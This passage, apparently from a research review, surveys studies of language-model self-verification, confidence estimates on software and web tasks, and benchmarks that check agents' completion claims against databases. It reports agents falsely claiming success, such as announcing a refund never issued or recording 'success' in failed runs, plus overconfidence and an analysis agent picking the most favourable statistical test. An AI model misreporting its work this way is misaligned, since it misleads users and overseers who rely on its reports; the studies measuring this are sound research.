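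The researchers conclude that the content of the feedback matters less than earlier work claimed, but their Blocksworld results fit this less well. Repeating the prompt solved 68% of those problems, while reporting the first error solved 87%. With 100 problems, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. VAL identifies the first action that can't be carried out and the condition it fails to meet, which gives the model information about the puzzle that a verdict doesn't. With only a bare "wrong" and the history, the model solved just 60%. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had found a smaller gap in the same direction, 74% with verdicts alone and 86% with the first error, and treated it as minor. Their comparison used only 50 problems, which is too few to settle the question.

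GPT-4 may have made better use of VAL's comments in Blocksworld because it was already fairly good at it. In Mystery Blocksworld, where the comments had the same form, it solved 8% of the problems with them and 9% without.

### Gains credited to reflection

In several prompting methods from 2023, such as Reflexion, a model writes down what went wrong and then tries again. The Reflexion paper compared these notes to a "'semantic' gradient signal" that gives the model a concrete direction for improvement. Stechly and colleagues' experiment suggests a stricter test, in which the same model gets the same number of tries and the same checker, but no notes. Without this comparison, a rise in the success rate can't show that the reflection helped, because the retries and the checker could have produced it on their own.

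They ran a comparison of this kind for Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes and rates intermediate steps while a search program decides which ones to pursue. Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of the Game of 24 problems at about the cost of 150 ordinary prompts. Asking GPT-4 directly up to 150 times, with SymPy checking the answers, solved 70%. This makes Tree of Thoughts look less impressive, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the repeated prompts relied on a perfect checker, whereas in Tree of Thoughts the model rated the intermediate steps itself.

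Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, note that earlier work on self-correction often relied on an oracle, a checker with access to the right answer. If the oracle also decides when to stop, accuracy cannot fall. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and when asked to reconsider, it corrects 6 wrong answers but changes 9 right ones to wrong. Its accuracy falls to 67%. If the experimenter instead asks it to reconsider only the answers that the labels mark as wrong, the 9 right answers stay unchanged and accuracy rises to 76%. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second the experimenter decides when it stops.

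A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own answers without outside feedback, which they called intrinsic self-correction. According to Bohnet and colleagues' summary, both GPT-4 and Llama-2 became less accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The models changed some right answers to wrong ones and failed to correct some wrong answers. Accuracy tended to fall less for stronger models, and the size of the drop also depended on the prompt.

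### Choosing the worked examples

People can also contribute before the model gives its first answer, by choosing the examples in the prompt. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) studied this in ReAct, a popular method in which the model writes short thoughts between its actions. The paper uses AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, where a task might be to find a spray bottle and put it on the toilet. A ReAct prompt for this game contains two worked examples with thoughts included. In the original ReAct experiments, both examples came from the same type of task as the model's own.

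Bhambri and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt at a time. When they replaced the thoughts in the examples with encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step, three of the five models did better than with the real thoughts. The other two did worse, including Claude Opus, which dropped from 56.6% to 30%. The newer of two GPT-4 versions did best with no thoughts. It completed 70% of tasks, compared with 26.7% under ReAct.

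Changing the examples had a much larger effect. When both examples came from a different type of task, none of the five models succeeded more than 7% of the time, even though the tasks shared most of their actions. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do the same with two. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%.

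Whoever wrote the successful prompts had therefore recognised the type of task and supplied the solution to a similar one, so the success rate partly reflected that person's work, though it was credited to the model. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 60 tasks each, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but every model's success rate collapsed when the examples were unrelated to the task. This result applies to models that need worked examples, not to agents that can do the same tasks from an instruction alone.

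### Telling the model how to check

The GPT-4 experiments had three main limits. All the tasks were formal puzzles, where a program could check answers perfectly. The researchers used a few fixed prompts, though they tried some variations. GPT-4 also had no tools such as Python, so it couldn't write and run the edge check itself.

The choice of prompt mattered a great deal. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nearly the same loop with models from October 2024. The model again proposed a plan, checked it and tried again, with no outside verdict. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%. With a majority vote among five self-checks, the rate was 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%. In Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane,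 Gemini improved from 60.7% to 93.2%.

These self-checking prompts gave the rules of the puzzle, including what must be true before each action and what the action changes. They then told the model to take each action in the plan in turn, look up its conditions, confirm that they held and write out the new state. Bohnet and colleagues removed these parts in turn on problems with three to seven blocks, where the model solved about 56% before any self-checking. With the full instructions, it solved 79.5% after ten rounds. Without the rules, it solved 74.4%. Removing the three-step procedure as well lowered this to 64%, and with only a general request to reason through the plan, it solved 57.5%, almost no gain.

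The earlier finding that self-checking adds little to planning no longer holds for Blocksworld or Logistics when the prompt explains how to check. Kambhampati had objected that a model asked to check a plan doesn't necessarily run a checking algorithm. Here the researchers, who knew what makes a plan valid, wrote the algorithm into the prompt, and the model carried it out in text and gave the verdict. Even with these instructions, Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, got no benefit from self-checking on Blocksworld.

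An outside check still worked better on the larger Blocksworld problems, where Gemini solved 79.5% with self-checking and 92.7% with VAL. Most of Gemini's remaining checking errors came from accepting wrong plans, and it rarely rejected a right one. This is the opposite of GPT-4's problem with graph colouring, and it is harder for a user to notice because the loop ends with an approval instead of running out of rounds.

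In Mystery Blocksworld, self-checking raised Gemini's success rate from 22.3% to 35.2%, and the outside plan checker VAL raised it only to 37.3%. A nearly perfect self-check was of limited use there because the model rarely produced a correct plan.

### Checking its own answers and those of other models

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) went beyond planning puzzles and tested 37 open models on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, sudoku, science questions and common sense. The researchers measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is the improvement a user would get by asking until the checker accepts an answer, however many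 tries that takes. The researchers found that verifier gain predicted the results of actual retries, and predicted them better with ten tries than with three.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in a different family. Stronger models were more accurate checkers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or closely related models. The gain shrank as the checker's own solutions became more similar to those it was checking. This is what one would expect if similar models share misunderstandings.

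Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why recent reasoning models gain little from self-checking. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Still, a small gain from an extra round of self-checking doesn't show that a model is unable to check. Under either explanation, the practical advice is to use a model from another family as the checker.

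### Checking facts

For facts, the number of mentions in the training data seems to matter. *The Future of Facts* trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them as training went on. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. More training usually closed this gap. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the original facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

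GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented events, they could neither recall the answer nor check it. With somewhat more documentation they could check but not recall, and with plenty they could do both. Earlier studies may have disagreed about whether models are better at checking facts than at producing them because they tested facts with different amounts of documentation.

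Checking was less reliable when a fact had changed. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version in the training data, the models gave the new answer when asked an open question. But when asked to check the old answer, they often confirmed it, and they confirmed the new one too. A user who asks the model to verify an outdated answer could therefore get a false confirmation. The tests mainly used wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, so they don't show how well the models would catch their own mistakes.

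### Checking mathematical proofs

Proofs in ordinary prose are a harder test because a single bad step can make a proof invalid. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models to judge proofs of olympiad-level problems. Language models had written the proofs and human experts had graded them. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

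These judges are useful for filtering proofs but can't certify them. Suppose a judge at the top of that range accepts 12.3% of wrong proofs and rejects 12.3% of right ones. If the solver produces a right proof on one try in five, only about 64% of the proofs this judge accepts will be right.

The wording of the prompt still had a large effect. Asking for strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because it made the model reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge who reads line by line can miss that a later part of the proof resolves an apparent gap. Step-by-step checking had helped with plans, where the state before each action determines whether it is valid, but a proof can't always be checked one step at a time.

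When the smaller models accepted flawed proofs, they often either repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, or filled in a missing argument themselves and gave the proof credit for it. Kambhampati's reader does much the same as the second group with a wedding plan. One remedy was to use this habit of filling gaps by asking the model to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

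The researchers used a coding agent to search for prompts that would catch different kinds of error. Their best combination used 12 separate calls to the judge and accepted a proof only if at least 8 approved it. On one benchmark, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, so the smaller model could judge proofs better than it did with an ordinary prompt. The resulting judge works without an answer key, but the search relied on correct proofs and grading guides to identify the errors in its training examples, and on expert grades to choose the final combination.

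## Experiments that ask models whether they succeeded

A stated probability of success shows how sure a model is, which a simple accept or reject does not. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure a model's calibration (whether the probabilities match actual success rates) and its discrimination (whether successes get higher probabilities than failures). Models have done fairly well on both with single questions of a familiar kind, but much worse with software tasks that take many steps.

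### Single questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In one experiment, they showed the model its own answer to a question with the options "True" and "False", and recorded the probability it gave to "True". In another, they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. For training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted how often it was right.

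After this training, the largest model predicted its success on new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The skill carried over only partly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.624 for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Adding arithmetic, story completion and Python to the training raised the Python figure to 0.881. It also raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752, although the training still included no GSM8K problems. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor, and the models mostly underestimated their chances of success.

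The models also had trouble judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability they assigned to "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Examples improved calibration more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder to judge because the model already rates them as plausible.

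A model could do well on these tests by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so at least a small part of its prediction was based on information specific to itself.

### Why a long task is a different test

Whether a model can answer a trivia question depends mostly on whether it has learned the fact, and the question's wording gives a good idea of how obscure that fact is. An agent starting work on a bug doesn't yet know what the relevant files contain or what its edits will break.

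Small errors of judgement also compound over many steps. Suppose a task needs 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. It will complete the whole task 67% of the time. If it estimates its success rate per step at 99%, its estimate for the whole task will be 82%, which is 15 percentage points too high.

On the other hand, an agent working on a long task gathers evidence as it reads code, sees error messages and finds out whether its first idea worked. Its estimate should therefore become more accurate, but a test with single questions can't show whether it does.

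### Estimates on 100 software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates before, during and after the work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks that require changes to about four files on average. All three models were recent when the study came out in February 2026, but their developers have since released stronger models.

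The researchers had a separate copy of the model, rather than the agent that wrote the patch, estimate the agent's success. This copy could read files and search the project's history but could not run code or tests. Before the work started, it saw only the task and the project. During the work, it saw what the agent had done so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and answered one of two prompts, which either asked whether the patch was correct or told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

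The table gives the average estimate in each case, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | Actual success | Before the work | After: is it correct? | After: find the bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All nine averages were well above the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%.

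Kaddour and colleagues also report the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, and all nine combinations in the table did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.77.

The evidence on discrimination is weaker. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the AUROC values are very uncertain. For GPT-5.2-Codex's verdicts on finished patches, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70. The verdicts could therefore be no better than guessing, or good enough to help decide which patches to review first.

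All three models had a slightly higher AUROC when they estimated the chance of success before the work than when they were asked afterwards whether the patch was correct. The differences aren't statistically significant, but it is odd that seeing the patch didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task difficult. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a patch whose logic looked sound, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

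### Falling confidence during the work

The estimates fell as the agents worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's average fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%.

GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude lost about as much confidence on the tasks they solved as on the tasks they failed, so a user could not have relied on the drop to decide which runs to stop early. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on solved tasks, by 46 points compared with 38. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but with so few successes this could be chance.

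The fall in Claude's average estimate may come partly from the prompt, which told it to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion. Records of unfinished work contain many false starts, whether or not the work eventually succeeds. When Claude saw only the finished patch, its average estimate went back up to 61%.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Telling the model to look for bugs lowered its average estimate by 12 to 15 points. In one case, the agent had to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier. It added one line that requested the identifier, but the patch failed. When asked whether the patch was correct, the model gave it an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, the model traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

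But the average estimate can fall without any such discovery. Suppose a model gives two tasks it solved 90% and 70% chances of success, and two tasks it failed 80% and 60%. Its average estimate is 75%, although it solved only half the tasks. Subtracting 25 points from every estimate lowers the average to 50%, which matches the success rate. The order of the tasks doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. The lower estimates are better calibrated here, but they don't separate solved tasks from failed ones any better.

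The bug-finding prompt seems only to have lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by keeping the original prompt and correcting its estimates with a formula fitted to the actual outcomes. The calibration error was then 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Because the original estimates barely separated successes from failures, the corrected ones must mostly lie close to 35%, the overall success rate. A user could learn from them how often the agent fails, but very little about whether a particular patch works.

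Estimates from the other two models fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones, by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini and by 16 compared with 8 for Claude. That would mean the search for bugs produced some real information, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-finding prompt cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work started, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. In a smaller comparison with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both gave GPT's patches higher scores than Gemini's, so the models don't simply favour their own work. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

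### Could faulty tests explain the gap?

Some of the recorded failures may be correct patches that faulty tests rejected. As a rough illustration, using assumptions that don't come from Kaddour and colleagues, suppose the tests reject every patch, even correct ones, for 30% of the tasks, and that the models would otherwise solve those tasks at their usual rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes would then come from 70 usable tasks, making its true success rate 50%. The same correction gives 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. These rates are still far below the 73%, 77% and 61% that the models estimated for their finished patches.

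For those estimates to be right on average, the tests would have to be wrong in this way on 52% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex, 56% for Claude and 71% for Gemini. Tests can also accept wrong patches, which makes the real gap larger than the measured one.

Faulty tests also lower the measured AUROC, because some of the supposed failures are successes and should get high scores. Under the 30% assumption, 15 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 failures would really be successes. If their scores resemble those of its other successes, counting them as successes raises its AUROC only from 0.58 to about 0.60.

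A more serious limitation is that the copy making the estimates couldn't run anything. The study measures how well a model judges a patch by reading it, and an agent that runs the program has better evidence.

### Asking the agent that does the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its answer.

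All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so in the early steps their estimates separated successes from failures better than at the start. But their confidence also kept rising slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps the separation was worse than at the start. Several of them improved again when they reviewed their submitted answers. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their final estimates than in their estimates after the first step. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than those that didn't.

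The rise in the Sonnet models' confidence seems to conflict with the fall that Kaddour and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and in one a separate copy of the model judged the work while in the other the agent judged its own. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. In both studies, though, seeing the work in progress did little to improve most models' judgements, and it made some models' judgements worse.

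### Deciding which tasks to attempt

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their estimates. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. It saw the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn about nothing on average, while a model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn about 50 cents per offer.

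GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate however often it failed, and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose because it had become more cautious. It hadn't become any better at telling which tasks it could solve, and it still predicted success more than half the time.

Lowering every estimate by the same amount adds no information, but it can still improve a model's decisions. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on half of the contracts and 70% on the other half, but can actually solve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it accepts whenever it expects to do better than break even, it takes every contract and only breaks even on average. If we subtract 30 points from each estimate, the model accepts only the first group and earns an average of 20 cents per accepted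 contract. It ranks the tasks exactly as before, but overconfidence had kept it from using the ranking. A model that can't rank its tasks at all would gain nothing from the same correction.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and they took losing contracts about as often as their stated confidence would justify. If a model had reported high confidence while privately expecting to fail, we would expect it to turn those contracts down. The overconfidence therefore seems to affect the models' actions as well as their reports, at least on short tasks with hidden reasoning switched off, as it was here.

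### Shopping, websites and household tasks

Stated confidence can be much better at ranking cases than at giving probabilities. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), five models reported at every step how confident they were that their next action would help complete the task. The tasks included shopping in a simulated web store, doing chores in a text-based house, and using copies of 11 real websites.

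For GPT-5.1, confidence at the last step separated successful from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90 in the store and 0.85 to 0.95 in the house, depending on the prompt. On the copied websites, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. Calibration was poor everywhere, with errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev concludes that the scores can rank cases but need correction before anyone reads them as probabilities. Some of this error may come from asking about the action rather than the whole task, since an action can be a sensible next step in a run that later fails.

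High AUROC values can also come from run length alone. Matsnev tried several ways of combining the scores from a whole run, and multiplying them together did extremely well on the household tasks. But it did about equally well after he replaced the scores with random numbers, because failed runs on these tasks were longer and multiplying gave longer runs lower scores. Scoring each run as one divided by its number of steps produced an AUROC of at least 0.957. To show that an agent's confidence is informative, researchers have to show that it predicts success better than run length does.

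The last-step scores aren't calculated from run length, though an agent's confidence may still drop when a run drags on. A failed household task is also often easy to notice, since the agent may never have found the object it was looking for, but a wrong patch can look just like a right one to someone who only reads it. This probably explains part of the difference between these results and those on SWE-bench Pro.

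### Data analysis

An agent that analyses data may have no tests for checking whether its conclusion is right. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, asked instead whether an agent can predict how stable its conclusion is. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.2-Codex answered yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. For each dataset, the agent repeated the analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as anonymous column names or a hint that the user expected a "yes". It also analysed 100 versions in which the researchers had shuffled every column, which destroyed any real relationship.

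A second agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of the other runs using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.34 for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, so the agent rarely made a strong prediction either way.

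This is a practical problem because a single run can mislead. According to the researchers' checks, the data did not support a "yes" for six of the 11 questions, but at least one run answered "yes" to each of those six. The agent sometimes reported strong relationships even in shuffled data. In some of these cases it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. The reviewing agent was given the code and the written conclusion, but its estimates hardly reflected how much the answers varied.

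Human analysts also disagree about data like these. When 29 teams studied the red-card question, 76% of their reports supported a "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs, and the strength of the human conclusions varied more. The correlation of 0.34 doesn't measure whether the conclusions were correct, since an agent could predict its own repeats perfectly and still make the same mistake in all of them.

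### Information that stays inside the model

A model whose stated confidence is inaccurate may still have better information internally. The probes from Zhang and colleagues and from Bottman and Oblomkov, described earlier, recovered information about right answers that the models did not fully use or report.

These results show that someone who trains a probe can extract the information. To train theirs, Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of intermediate answers that another model had marked right or wrong by comparing them with the known solutions. The probes also tended to do worse on tasks unlike those they were trained on. For one model, probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of about 0.8 on similar mathematics problems but only 0.56 to 0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the logic puzzles did only slightly better, so the low scores were partly due to the puzzles and not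 just the change of task.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on earlier points in the reasoning. When the model had completed only 10% of the stretch leading up to its next answer, these probes could partly predict whether that answer would be right. The model had no finished answer to check at that point, so the probes may be detecting how hard the problem is, or whether the model has started with a promising approach. The prediction improved again just before the answer appeared, which is consistent with the activations also carrying information about the answer itself.

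A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They traced the model's self-checking to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from verifying its answers, which is stronger evidence of an internal check than a probe can give. But a correct CountDown answer matches a number in the question. Lee and colleagues also found similar components in a general reasoning model, although they didn't show that these could judge a software patch.

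None of these studies applied a probe to agents working on long software tasks, so we don't know whether GPT-5.2-Codex's activations contained a better estimate of success than the ones it gave.

Changing the question can also reveal information that a single confidence score misses. Matsnev removed details from half of the household tasks, so that an agent might have to "put a mug somewhere", and let the agents ask for clarification. When the prompt asked only for confidence in the next action, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 26% of the incomplete tasks. When a separate question asked whether the request was fully specified, this rose to 48%, and the model also asked less often when nothing was missing. It could evidently recognise more gaps than it had acted on. But in the web store, the extra question barely helped GPT-5.1, which still noticed only about one incomplete request in ten.

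### Training models to report their uncertainty

Developers can also train models to give better estimates. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 by adding a reward for calibration to reinforcement learning, as Kaddour and colleagues note in their survey of related work.

A reward of this kind can use the Brier score, where a model loses points equal to the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose the model solves 35% of its tasks. If it always says 73%, it loses 0.37 points per task on average. If it always says 35%, it loses 0.23, the lowest loss possible with a single number. Training can therefore remove a lot of overconfidence without teaching the model which tasks it has solved. To lower its loss further, the model has to get better at telling solved tasks from unsolved ones. For example, if it can sort its tasks into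 two equal groups with success rates of 10% and 60%, and states those probabilities, its average loss falls to 0.165.

Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the whole model when they trained it to predict its own success. It may therefore have learned new signs of difficulty as well as how to report information it already had, so its better score doesn't prove that it already knew whether it would succeed. The improvement on GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data, shows that some of what it learned was general. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fit a probe before the training and compare its accuracy with that of the model's reports afterwards. If the reports improve only enough to match the probe, the training has mainly improved reporting.

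Developers could also ask the model for a separate account of what went wrong and reward that account only for honesty. Admitting a failure would then not lower the reward for the task itself, which removes the incentive described earlier to claim success. This should work best for shortfalls that the transcript shows, such as a test the agent never ran, because both the model and the grader can find them there. If neither detects a bug, the account can omit it and still receive the full reward for honesty.

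## Benchmarks that compare claims of completion with the actual result

A program can also check an agent's claim that it has finished a task if the task leaves a trace in a database, a file or a simulated world.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to change a booking and refund the difference. The agent replies that it has refunded $686 to the customer's card, but it never issued the refund. In a benchmark, the airline is a simulated database and a second language model plays the customer. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state a correct solution would have produced. The run fails because the refund is missing, regardless of what the agent wrote. It is also a false success, because the agent claimed to have issued the refund. If the agent had said it couldn't issue the refund, the run would be an honest failure.

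### False claims in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* sorted runs in this way for tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The paper used 9,876 published runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The database check passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

The study separated false successes from honest failures by searching each failed run's closing message for certain wording. It counted "successfully", "has been", or mention of a refund with a dollar amount as a claim of success. It counted phrases such as "I cannot", or an offer to transfer the customer to a human, as an admission of failure. Messages with both or neither were ambiguous. A person read and labelled 200 of the unambiguous runs, and 91.5% of their labels matched the automatic ones. The percentages in the table are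 shares of the failed runs.

| | All runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share of failed runs with a false claim varied widely, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 30–35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but it reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Its results show that reasoning doesn't reliably prevent false claims, though one model isn't enough to show that reasoning causes them.

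### Why telecom may be different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. A simulated customer who is told that a refund is coming has no bank account to check. In the telecom tasks, which include repairing a phone's connection, the customer can also act and see whether the repair worked. If the agent wrongly says that the connection is back, the customer can point out the error before the conversation ends.

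If this explains the 3%, the telecom agents may be no better at recognising success than the airline agents. The customer checks the result for them, as the user did with the three patches, and the agent's final message then reflects what the customer found.

The study treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only one of the three domains where the customer can check, and only 15 false successes occurred there. The tasks also differ in other ways. Some phrases counted as claims, such as "refunded", "booked" and "cancelled", suit an airline or a shop better than a phone repair, so the search may have missed some false claims in telecom. A better test would keep the airline tasks the same except for letting the customer look up the refund.

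### Agents that record their own status

The study also used AppWorld, the set of tasks in simulated personal apps. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so the evidence doesn't depend on the wording of a message. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so the study left them out. The other two recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and it was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

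These agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are far behind current models. The figure also leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same two designs stopped without recording a status. If we count these as failures too, the share of failures with a false claim falls to 49%.

False claims of success accompanied 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. An agent that detects a problem on an easy task can often fix it, so the remaining failures are more likely to be ones it didn't detect. In tasks with the music service Spotify, 94.5% of failures came with a claim of success, compared with 65.2% for Amazon. According to the study, a failed purchase may be harder to overlook than a failed task that mostly involves reading.

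### LLM judges and confident endings

A company that can't check the database after every conversation might give the transcript to an LLM judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, using several prompts. The judges had to give false successes a higher failure score than real successes.

The best combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researcher had removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same model scored 0.58. A checklist and an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn didn't help much. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.63 even with the full task specification, including the expected actions.

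On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs that ended with a confident claim of completion than for runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the actual outcome. A judge is right to treat an admission as evidence of failure, but a claim of completion should count for much less, because agents also make such claims when they have failed. As a result, these judges are more likely to flag an agent that admits it couldn't issue the refund than one that falsely says it did.

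The study also reports that judges did poorly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this result can't show whether they recognise success, because the test compared false successes with honest failures and included no real successes. A perfect judge of completion would give both groups the same low score, since both had failed, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

Four of the five judges were models from 2024 or early 2025, and several of the agents they judged were newer. A stronger judge, or one that could query the database, might do better. The judges in this study had the transcript, and some also had the task specification, but none could query the database.

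### Detecting false claims from word patterns

Much simpler programs did better than the judges on tau2-bench. These programs counted words and pairs of words in the agents' messages and learned from labelled examples which were more common in false successes. On tasks that weren't in the training data, their AUROC was about 0.83 to 0.85.

It is surprising that word counts work at all, since an agent that really issued the refund could write the same sentence. Some of the signal may come from the labels, because only false successes had to contain a phrase from the study's list of claims. The study tested for this by removing the 30 most useful terms, and the score barely changed. It also removed the closing message from the full conversation, and the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924 (these scores are higher because the same tasks could appear in both training and testing). The rest of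 the conversation therefore contains useful patterns, although some may just identify the kinds of request that often go wrong.

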